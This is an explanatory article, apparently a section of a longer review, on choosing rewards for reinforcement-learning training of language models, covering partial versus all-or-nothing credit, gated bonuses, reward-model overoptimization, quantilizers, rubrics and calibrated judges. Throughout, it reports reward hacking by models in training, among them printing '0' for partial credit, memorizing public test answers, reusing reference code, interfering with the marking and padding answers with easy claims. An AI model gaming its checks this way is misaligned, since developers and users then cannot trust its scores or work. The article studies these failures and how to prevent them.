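DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, wrote a correct program for each of 392 problems on which an early version of the model had produced no fully correct one. It then compared every failed program with the correct one. Some failed programs were "helpful", meaning that they took the right approach and needed a small repair. Others were "harmful" because they used a different algorithm, ran too slowly, or relied on shortcuts that happened to suit the tests.

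The share of tests passed did not reliably distinguish helpful failures from harmful ones. On 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds of failure (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program beat the best-scoring helpful one. One problem was to compute, for every position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program that worked with enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, and it needed a new method to pass the rest. A more promising program scored lower because of a logical error, but fixing that error might have been enough to make it pass.

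Misranking of this kind makes programs in the same group pull the model in conflicting directions. On 225 of the 392 problems, or 57.4%, the update would have reinforced at least one harmful program while suppressing at least one helpful one. To measure the net effect, Li and colleagues made a tiny update from each group and computed the change in the log-probability of the correct program:

Δ = log π_new(correct program) − log π_old(correct program)

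A positive Δ means the update made the correct program more likely. When the reward gave partial credit and the group contained no fully correct program, Δ clustered near zero. Adding a reworded version of the correct program to the group made Δ clearly positive under either reward.

These measurements fit the training results, but they probably overstate the problem. The score still ranked a helpful program first or tied for first on nearly two thirds of the mixed problems, and a group of 16 programs can easily include one misjudged program of each kind. The probe also tracked only one correct program per problem, so it could have missed progress towards a different correct solution.

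Li and colleagues tried two fixes for partial credit in the main setting. The first gave harder tests more weight, with tests sorted into easy, medium and hard by the pass rates of several models. It reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, no better than plain partial credit. The second used partial credit for the first 256 updates and all-or-nothing marking for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as all-or-nothing marking throughout.

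The experiment covers fairly small models that submit one program and get one score. *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026) uses the share of hidden tests passed as the reward in a different setting, where the model revises its program over several rounds and sees one failed public test after each. A graded score is more useful there because it can reward a second draft for improving on the first.

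### The case against partial credit, and the case for it

DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model from 2025, is a well-known example of all-or-nothing training. A program earned 1 if it passed all the sampled tests and 0 otherwise. For problems with many tests, the developers used the 15 with the most complex inputs. They rejected partial credit because it could lead to reward hacking, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* describes the tricks they wanted to avoid, such as printing memorized answers to public tests or handling simple edge cases without solving the problem.

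The model's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 53% to 60.6%, so all-or-nothing rewards can work in a large training run. DeepCoder's result doesn't show how partial credit would have done on the same problems. The closest evidence comes from *Agnostics* (2025), which trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in the language Lua. It gave a reward of 1 for passing every test and tried a reward of 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. During training, the average partial reward rose faster than the full reward. The models began presenting their answers as a "draft" and submitting programs that ignored the question, such as ones that printed "0". They scored below the comparison model, and far below it on problems from the same source as the training set.

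A short calculation shows why. Printing "0" earns 0.2 almost every time. Suppose that a serious attempt succeeds with probability *p* and crashes or times out with probability *q*. Its expected reward is

*p* + 0.2(1 − *p* − *q*)

which exceeds 0.2 only if *p* is greater than *q* ÷ 4. If 40% of serious attempts crash, the model has to solve more than 10% of them before trying beats printing "0". On hard problems, a bonus meant to encourage the model teaches it to give up.

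The share of tests passed is a safer form of partial credit, since a program must get some answers right to earn it, and Li and colleagues' runs didn't collapse in this way. It also helps when the tests contain mistakes. In the training data for *X-Coder* (2026), which rewards the share of tests passed, 5.27% of the tests had the wrong expected answer. If such errors are independent, a set of ten tests has a 42% chance of containing at least one, and all-or-nothing marking then gives every correct program zero. With partial credit, a correct program loses only about a tenth of a point for each bad test. Other programs in the group often lose the same amount, and subtracting the group average then cancels the error, but it doesn't cancel errors that affect only some of the programs.

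Luo, Tan and colleagues dealt with the same problem in DeepCoder by cleaning the data. They report that flawed or missing tests in popular datasets often produced zero or misleading rewards, which destabilized training, so they kept only problems whose official solution passed every test. This ensures that full marks are attainable, but it doesn't detect missing tests. The case for partial credit is much stronger when developers can't clean the tests.

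### Mathematics and short answers

A mathematics problem usually has one final answer, with no equivalent of passing seven tests out of ten. If the correct answer is 42, an answer of 41 isn't a better attempt than 400 just because it is closer, so a binary reward is the natural choice. Verma finds that problems here come more often from reading the answer than from scoring it. A checker that compares strings will mark 0.75 wrong when the reference says 3/4, and a length limit can cut off a correct solution before its last line. Both faults make the reward look too sparse, and partial credit would only hide them. A separate bonus for correct formatting brings back the "0" problem, because the model can earn it without solving anything.

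Questions with short verbal answers do allow grading. The strict rule, exact match, pays 1 if the answer equals the reference after minor clean-up. The usual graded alternative is word overlap, or F1:

F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "Leonardo da Vinci" and the model answers "da Vinci", exact match gives 0 and F1 gives 2 × 2 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The graded score is clearly more sensible here. But if the reference is "12.5 million" and the model answers "13.5 million", F1 still gives the wrong number 0.5.

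In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) compared exact-match and word-overlap rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model learning when to use a search engine or run code. They repeated the whole training process with only the reward changed, then scored both versions by exact match on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The average scores were almost identical, at 48.0 with the exact-match reward and 48.2 with word overlap, but the effects differed by type of question. Word overlap improved results on factual questions, from 40.4 to 41.6 on HotpotQA and from 21.1 to 22.9 on MuSiQue. It worsened them on school mathematics and on questions about company accounts, where a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong. A developer with both kinds of question would do better to choose the reward by answer type than to look for one that is best overall.

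Grading may also help GRPO more than the near-tie suggests. Kumar and colleagues' method trains a critic, a component that predicts the final reward, and scores each answer against that prediction. The model can therefore learn from a wrong answer even if every other attempt also failed, so a graded reward has less to add.

Sometimes the graded score directly measures what the developer wants. In Verma's example, a model locates an object in a picture by drawing a box around it. The reward is the area its box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so a higher score means a better box. Word overlap and the share of tests passed are only correlated with what the developer wants, so training can raise those scores without improving the answers.

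### Adding goals besides correctness

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions using a search tool. When rewarded for correctness alone, the agent stopped improving at around step 2,000, with scores below those of a published 3-billion-parameter agent. Verma then switched to a graded reward based on word overlap and made two fixes to the training method. Training stopped collapsing, and scores rose somewhat. Verma considers the switch to word overlap the most important of the three changes, but they were made together, so the runs don't show how much each one contributed.

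The agent still tended to answer from memory, so Verma built a reward from a weighted sum of five parts, including a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text and penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. By step 1,000 the training reward had climbed to about 0.50 as the agent collected points for looking well-researched, while exact match on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% to 19.9%. At step 1,302 the run collapsed, with very long answers that hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

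The repair was a conditional reward. If *b* stands for all the extras together, the new formula is

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × *b*

where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)). The multiplier on *b* is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. With extras worth 0.5, the plain sum pays 0.5 for a wrong answer, and the gated version pays nothing. According to Verma, this ended the exploitation. The same reward without the gate did worse, and word overlap alone led to pointless repeated searching and a collapse at about step 600.

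The gate has two weaknesses. First, the extras have no effect on a model that always fails. Second, the penalties apply only to correct answers, so a model that answers wrongly isn't penalized for twenty useless searches. In a later formula for web agents, Verma keeps penalties for loops and rewards for valid tool calls outside the gate and puts only the efficiency bonuses inside it.

These accounts describe individual runs, and their measurements are unreliable. Two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma doesn't resolve this discrepancy, which is larger than the fall in accuracy that revealed the hacking. The diagnosis is still believable because the collapse happened repeatedly and the arithmetic of the sum is simple. The size of the improvement from the gate is much less certain.

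### When no attempt succeeds, or all of them do

Binary rewards still produce zero-signal groups. Developers can address this by giving partial credit or by changing which problems the model practises on.

DAPO discards such groups during training, but DeepCoder's developers decided against this because it added too much running time, according to Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*. Instead, they measured difficulty beforehand and removed unsuitable problems from part of the coding data. Filtering once takes less time, but the difficulty measurements go out of date. A problem that the model solved one time in ten at the start may become trivial halfway through, so a long run needs fresh measurements.

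Neither approach helps with problems that the model never solves. For those, a developer can start with easier versions, first train the model on worked examples, or begin with a stronger model. Verma advises confirming that the model sometimes succeeds before starting reinforcement learning. Problems can also be too easy, which is why Luo and colleagues left out two popular collections, KodCode and LeetCode.

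A length limit is also a cutoff, though developers may not notice they have set one. Under a hard limit, a sound argument that is cut off one line before its conclusion gets the same zero as nonsense. DAPO, published in 2025, softened this with a penalty that starts some way below the limit and grows steadily to its full size. Cutting a few words from an answer that is slightly too long then raises its score, whereas under a hard limit it makes no difference unless it brings the answer within the limit.

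DeepCoder borrowed a different idea from DAPO and did not count cut-off answers for or against the model in training. Its answers grew longer. With room for about 64,000 tokens, DeepCoder scored 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, against 53.0% for the model it started from. With only 16,000 tokens, it scored 45.6% against 50.2%, because the limit cut off many of its answers. The developers wanted long reasoning, but someone building a product that must answer quickly would have been better off with a gradual penalty.

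### How cheating on tests takes hold

Developers can leave loopholes in their tests by accident. *Steering RL Training* argues that one such loophole, which lets a model's own code interfere with the marking, is close to mistakes researchers could easily make when setting up a coding task. With this loophole present, Qwen3-4B cheated or tried to cheat in only 0.09% of its answers before training. At that rate, an update of 1,024 programs, the size Li and colleagues used, would still include about one such answer.

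How strongly training reinforces a cheat depends on how well the honest attempts score. If 15 honest programs fail and one cheat passes, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of +3.9. If eight honest programs also pass, the cheat's advantage is only about +0.9, and training reinforces those eight just as strongly. Problems that are far too hard are therefore dangerous as well as wasteful. Partial credit helps a little. In the first example, if eight of the 15 honest failures had earned credit for passing 30% of the tests and the other seven for passing 70%, the cheat's advantage would be about +2.1, still the highest in the group.

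*Kevin* (2025) reports this pattern in models that write fast code for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often passed by reusing the reference code it was supposed to replace, and the researchers think these were probably the only answers earning any reward. They switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that could solve more of the problems without reusing that code. It still sometimes optimized the easy operations and left the important one unchanged, so they also made the reward conditional on avoiding this known shortcut, giving zero to any answer that relied on the ready-made operations.

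Hidden tests, which the model never sees, can limit the damage from cheating. *X-Coder* examined 700 programs written by its trained model and found signs of cheating in 60, mostly memorized answers to the sample cases. Of those 60, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct algorithm, so cheating added almost nothing to the benchmark score. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to provoke this behaviour, combines hidden tests with AI judges, checks for altered test files, and human review. Its results suggest choosing among these methods by purpose, because the best one for keeping scores accurate isn't necessarily the best for finding every instance of cheating.

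### The order of choices

The order matters because a mistake at an early step can look like a mistake at a later one. If the reward stays at zero, partial credit may seem necessary when the cause is a checker that can't parse fractions. Verma recommends testing the reward on a few hand-made answers, including some that are nearly right, before training.

| Choice, in order | Reasonable starting point | Sign of failure |
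|---|---|---|
| Checker | Run it on answers known to be right, wrong and nearly right | Right answers score zero |
| Problems | Ones the model solves sometimes | Most groups pass or fail as a whole |
| Credit for the answer | All-or-nothing for programs and numbers, word overlap for names | Partial credit rises faster than full success |
| Extra goals | Pay bonuses only for correct answers | Reward rises while held-out accuracy falls |
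| Length | A gradual penalty, ending at the limit users will have | The trained model does worse than the original at that limit |
| Protection against cheating | Hidden tests, and no access to the marking | Success rises on the training tests but not on the hidden ones |

At the third step, a developer who suspects that all-or-nothing marking is too sparse can start with partial credit and switch to all-or-nothing marking once most groups contain a full success. Whether this was worthwhile depends on the rate of fully correct answers on held-out problems, measured at the number of attempts users will get. Average reward is not a valid comparison, because the same program can earn different amounts under the two rules.

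## Choosing a reward when quality has to be judged

Unit tests and answer keys can't determine whether a summary is good or a reply is tactful, so developers need another source of scores for such tasks. Yang and colleagues describe two besides fixed rules. One is a reward model trained on pairs of answers, each pair labeled with the answer that a person or another AI preferred. The other is an AI judge that grades each answer, often against a list of criteria called a rubric.

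Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties scores to preferences:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

The sigmoid function σ, which also appears in Verma's conditional reward, turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that people prefer A, and if A scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. The scores have no maximum, so a model in training can always earn more reward by raising them.

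### What happens when a learned score is pushed too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as training raises a learned score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

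They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, averaged over the answers the new model gives. A model that gave only the best 1% of its former answers, in the same proportions as before, would have a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed two formulas:

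best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Best-of-*n* means sampling *n* answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast exploiting the proxy's errors reduces that gain. In the best-of-*n* formula, quality peaks at *d* = α ÷ 2β and falls back to its starting level by twice that distance, although the proxy score has kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

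Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then the expected gain in quality is the gain in proxy score times

variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score is a real gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Quality falls only when there is a worse problem, such as kinds of answers that the proxy consistently overrates and that become more common as optimization continues.

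Gold scores rose as the proxy got larger and was trained on more data, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making the language model larger didn't bring the peak in gold score much closer.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much data is worth. They treat the possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* the KL divergence and *p* the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

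gain ≤ *s* × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

The best of *m* draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *s* lies about *s*√(2 ln *m*) above the average. Since *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* answers, the best answer in the data lies at most about *s*√(2 ln 2*M*) above the average. Moving further from the starting model beyond that point doesn't help, because the data contain no information about which answers are better.

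The tests used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, and *M* itself explained 57.1%. The results are therefore good evidence that peak quality grows slowly with *M*, but not of the exact formula. If the formula holds with *p* = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

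The theory predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues saw a decline, because its proof assumes the proxy is the best estimate the data allow, while real reward models also have systematic errors. Collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model slows overoptimization, but each round brings a smaller gain, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also note that the decline can start before training has gone through the data once, even in methods that have no separate reward model.

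Developers usually add a KL divergence penalty to the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on gold score as stopping training early. It kept the model from going as far past the peak in gold score, but the score at any given KL divergence was no higher than without the penalty.

### Flattening the score

A developer can also transform the score so that very high values earn little or nothing extra. Let *x* be the answer's score minus the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use σ(*x*) as the reward, which by the Bradley–Terry formula is the probability that the reward model prefers the new answer to the reference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use its logarithm, ln σ(*x*).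 A cap is simpler still and pays the raw score up to some maximum. The table gives the reward for a small improvement, per point of raw score:

| Answer's score, relative to the reference | Raw score | Cap at +2 | σ(*x*) | ln σ(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points below | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 points above | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The sigmoid and its logarithm reward good answers similarly but bad ones very differently. Improving a terrible answer raises the logarithm by almost the full amount of the improvement, but it barely raises the sigmoid, which increases fastest when the answer is about as good as the reference.

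Wang, Nagpal and colleagues give an example of what flattening prevents. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 99% chance of beating the reference and another a 99.9% chance. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's likelihood relative to the first by ten. Training on the logarithm multiplies it by only 1.01. A reader would hardly notice the difference between the two answers, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

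Fu and colleagues compared several transformations on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. They trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that uses a critic, for one pass through about 33,000 examples. Another AI model then compared the trained models' answers with those the model gave before reinforcement learning, correcting for length. A score of 50% means no change.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
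| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1, using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its range moves up with the model's average score, so the reward has no fixed ceiling. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced hacking, and a lower one worked better. The shape of the reward curve also matters. When the reward was a steep sigmoid centred 3 points above the reference, which is close to a cutoff, the model learned little at first and ended up hacking the reward.

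These figures overstate the benefit of flattening because they come from the end of training, after the raw-score model had collapsed. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid hardly improved the best checkpoint, the best version of the model saved during training. The sigmoid mainly keeps quality high for longer, so stopping at exactly the right time matters less. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score didn't cause a collapse, so the sigmoid had little to fix.

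The evidence on the logarithm conflicts. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that it helped at every strength of KL penalty they tried, but in the comparison by Fu and colleagues it left the model slightly worse than before. Overall, the evidence supports some kind of flattening more strongly than it supports any particular curve.

Flattening also helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because extreme rewards can destabilize a critic, and GRPO doesn't have one. Another likely reason is that GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes the flattening. If half of a group scores 4 points above the reference and the other half scores 5 points above it, the sigmoid shrinks the gap from 1 to about 0.01, but the advantages are still −1 and +1. A hard cap below 4 would have made this a zero-signal group, because every reward would be the same.

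All these methods make the reward less sensitive to the difference between good and excellent answers. That is a sensible tradeoff if the reward model can't tell the two apart anyway, but a worse one for developers who want the best possible answers and have a judge that can recognize them.

### Stopping at a set level

Sometimes the developer wants as much as possible of one quality and only enough of another. Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, trains one model to score helpfulness and a second to score harm, which it calls cost. It then solves

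maximize average helpfulness − β × KL divergence, subject to average cost ≤ τ

where τ is the highest acceptable average cost. The usual solution subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above τ and falls while it is below. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed weight and a penalty that is zero until the limit:

penalty = λ × max(average cost − τ, 0)

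A model slightly over the limit pays a slight penalty, so this is not a notch. Below the limit, greater safety earns nothing.

Both formulas limit the average cost, which works well for problems that build up gradually, such as long-windedness, but poorly for rare disasters. If 1% of answers have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, the average is 0.01, well within a limit of 0.05. When a harm is unacceptable even once in a hundred answers, a developer needs a requirement on each answer.

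A constraint can also keep training from pursuing a learned score past a set value. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of a method by Moskovitz and colleagues. The researchers first train without a KL penalty, plot the proxy score against a gold model's score, and find the proxy value at which the two diverge. They then train a new model only up to that value. This avoids the range where the gold score falls, but finding the value requires a full extra run and a trusted measure of quality, and it has to be found again for each new reward model.

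### Sampling from the best fraction

Caps and constraints are forms of satisficing, or accepting any result that is good enough. A pure satisficer has no reason to prefer an honest answer that passes the cutoff to one that passes by exploiting a flaw. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer addresses this by specifying how to choose among the acceptable answers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose goal gives it no reason to avoid causing a crash.

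A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the answers an ordinary model would give. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks from those in proportion to their original probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the cutoff as the lowest score *M* for which

P(score > *M*) ≤ *q*

Apart from ties at the cutoff, every answer above it becomes 1 ÷ *q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So if the expected harm from the base distribution is *H*, the expected harm from the quantilizer is at most *H* ÷ *q*, even if nobody knows which answers are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked the apples.

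Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the score and always gets the highest score. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% picks such an answer 1% of the time, as does best-of-100. Best-of-10,000 picks one 63% of the time, and a perfect maximizer always does. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve, the quantilizer averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for best-of-100 and 3.9 for best-of-10,000. The quantilizer therefore averages about 1.2 standard deviations less than best-of-10,000, but its risk of picking an exploit stays the same however many answers it has to choose from.

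The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one answer in 100 is dangerous and scores highly, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% may choose only dangerous answers. The risk also grows with repeated use. If each of 100 independent choices has a 1% risk of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If a task needs an answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts, a quantilizer will almost never give it.

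Cutoffs and KL penalties together behave much like a quantilizer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues use the standard result that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength γ gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(reward ÷ γ)

If every answer above a cutoff gets the same reward, the exponential is the same for each, so their relative probabilities don't change. As γ shrinks, the probability of answers below the cutoff approaches zero and the policy becomes a quantilizer. A graded reward keeps shifting probability towards the highest-scoring answers, including any exploits. Real training only approximates the formula, but it explains why a binary reward can change a model's other habits less.

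### Adding criteria up or requiring them

Rubrics have spread quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 replaced its ordinary reward models with a judge guided by rubrics. For Kimi K3, an AI judge writes a rubric and then ranks the answers in a tournament of paired comparisons. A rubric splits a vague question into several that are easier to check, but someone still has to decide how to combine the results.

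Suppose a user asks for the usual dose of a medicine. The rubric gives two points for the right dose and one each for mentioning side effects, mentioning interactions, citing a source and having a clear layout. In the last column, an answer earns marks only if the dose is right. The right dose earns half the marks, and the other half depends on the share of extras included.

| Answer | Points, as a share of six | Everything required | Dose required, extras graded |
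|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, all four extras | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Right dose, one extra | 0.50 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Right dose, all four extras | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the points scores a well-presented wrong answer above a plain right one. Requiring an answer to meet every criterion avoids this but gives the plain right answer no credit. The conditional reward ranks all three answers sensibly. It gives half marks for the correct dose alone because otherwise a correct answer with no extras would score the same as a wrong one.

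Wang, Nagpal and colleagues offer a softer requirement by adding the logarithms ln σ(*x*) for the separate qualities. The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect, if the judgements are independent for a given answer. In their example, one answer has a 90% chance of being good enough on each of two qualities, while another has 45% on one and 99% on the other. Adding the raw scores *x* gives both answers the same total. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, so training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

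Each added requirement makes the reward depend more on the judge's accuracy. If a judge correctly recognizes each satisfied criterion 95% of the time, an answer that meets five required criteria passes all five only 77% of the time. It is therefore better to require only a few things that the judge can check reliably and without which an answer is useless. Verma's search agent had one requirement, correctness, and its bonuses stopped causing trouble once they depended on it.

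When a judge gives a single overall grade, the developer can't see how it combined the criteria. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained a model using a judge that rated overall quality from 0 to 10, and the share of wrong claims in long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the grade by only 0.1. The judge gave more weight to detail, so training did little to reward accuracy.

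### All or nothing for factual errors

Chen and colleagues wanted a model to make fewer false statements without getting worse at other things. Their binary reward gives each long answer a single score. The system searches web pages collected in advance for passages relevant to the answer, and a 32-billion-parameter model checks the answer against those passages. The answer scores 1 if the model finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

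The main graded alternative, VeriScore, splits an answer into separate claims and sets the reward to the share that the web pages support. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO under each reward. The figures below are percentages. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares chat answers.

| Reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
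| Judge's grade, 0 to 10 | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

On long answers, the binary reward cut errors only slightly more than VeriScore did, but VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, while the binary reward lowered it by less than one. On short questions, the binary reward also gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know", and the model declined to answer 55% of the questions in one of the two test sets, so the short-question results partly measure willingness to abstain.

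VeriScore did damage as a reward because a model can raise its share of supported claims without removing any errors. An answer with five right claims and five wrong ones scores 0.5. Adding ten obvious, correct claims raises the score to 0.75, while the binary reward stays at 0. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of padding, along with vague, high-level statements that are hard to get wrong.

The binary reward favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is free of errors 59% of the time, and one with thirty claims only 4% of the time. VeriScore would give both an average score of 0.9. In the main experiment this pressure was useful, because biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. When the KL penalty was too weak, however, the model gave brief, uninformative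 answers. In one set of tests this happened at a penalty of 0.001 but not at 0.003, yet the main run on Qwen3-8B used 0.001 successfully, so developers have to find a suitable value for each model. As a further safeguard, the researchers stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

The cutoff alone doesn't explain the binary reward's better results, because the two rewards also check answers in different ways. Chen and colleagues therefore tested some combinations. Turning VeriScore into a pass/fail reward with a cutoff at 0.5 still harmed general quality. When the binary reward's checker instead graded answers from 0 to 10, the model exploited the checker's bias towards certain styles. A model trained on the share of claims not contradicted by the web pages drifted towards true but less relevant statements. The reward that worked combined judging the whole answer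 with allowing no errors. A cutoff at 0.5 gives full reward to an answer that is half wrong, so it isn't surprising that it did worse.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

Safety training has traditionally applied a cutoff to the user's request. The model learned to comply fully if a request seemed harmless and to refuse if it seemed dangerous. This works badly for questions that both a student and an attacker might ask, such as how a pathogen spreads. A small change in wording can turn a complete answer into a refusal.

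In 2025 OpenAI replaced this line with safe completions, an approach that grades the answer for safety and helpfulness. OpenAI reported that its models became safer and more helpful, with the clearest safety gains on dual-use questions of this kind, though it was evaluating its own method.

A simple way to combine two such grades is to multiply them, so that helpfulness counts only as far as the answer is safe. If both run from 0 to 1, full laboratory instructions might get 0.1 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and a bare refusal the reverse, so each scores 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might get 0.95 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a score of 0.57. This rewards the model for giving the useful part of an answer that is safe to give.

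Grading safety also lets an answer make up for being less safe by being more helpful, which a developer may not want. An answer with 0.8 for safety and 1 for helpfulness scores 0.8, more than a completely safe answer with 0.7 for helpfulness. That may be acceptable for mild harms, but for severe ones it is better to require every answer to reach a minimum safety grade before its helpfulness counts.

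### A judge that knows how sure it is

A judge's grade of 0.8 usually has no fixed meaning. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained a model using a calibrated judge, whose stated probabilities match how often answers are correct. About 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct.

Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter model that reads a mathematics problem and a solution, without the answer key, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, because judges tend to favour an option for its position. They then correct the probability *p* with two numbers, *a* and *b*, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models:

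reward = σ(*a* × ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) + *b*)

The fit gave *a* = 1.036 and *b* = −0.556, so a raw probability of 50% becomes a reward of 0.36.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,584 problems for 100 updates and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH500. In a second experiment, they used only the 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, for 50 updates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

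| Reward | All problems | Hard problems only |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 | – |
| Comparison judge, calibrated the same way | 75.5 | – |
| Main judge | 76.8 | 74.1 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 75.3 |
| Answer key plus step credit | – | 75.7 |

With the full set of problems, the main judge trained the model as well as the answer key did. The random reward barely helped, so the gain came from the judge's information. But the experiment doesn't show that careful calibration produces a better model. The comparison judge, built on the same model, took its probabilities from ordinary next-word predictions. These were also corrected, but were about half as accurate. The model trained with this judge finished only 1.3 points behind, and a gap that small could be chance. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it depends mainly on the judge ranking them correctly.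 And in 57% of the groups, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, which left little for better probabilities to improve.

The hard problems exposed a weakness in the calibration. Only 17% of the answers in that run were correct, but the judge gave them an average probability of 28%. In this experiment the reward also included step credit, a grade for how far the solution got before its first error:

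reward = *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.5 × progress

where *r* is the judge's probability that the answer is correct. Correct answers received 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41. The answer key separates them by a full point, so it gives a much stronger signal.

The best result came from using the answer key to reward correct answers and giving wrong ones half their progress score. A wrong answer can never score more than 0.5, and the model can still learn from groups with no correct answer, which made up between 42% and 51% of groups in that run. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports from small experiments that graded credit can teach behaviour that a model almost never shows at first, where all-or-nothing rewards fail. On MATH500, though, adding step credit to the answer key raised the score by just 0.4 points, with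 a 95% confidence interval from −1.3 to +2.1. Li and colleagues' results on partial credit for code are a reason not to assume that this gain is real.

Each result comes from a single training run of one small model on mathematics, with a much larger model as judge. Step credit also slowed training. On the hard problems, an update took about 4 minutes with the answer key, 8 with step credit added, and 13.5 when the judge alone provided both parts of the reward.

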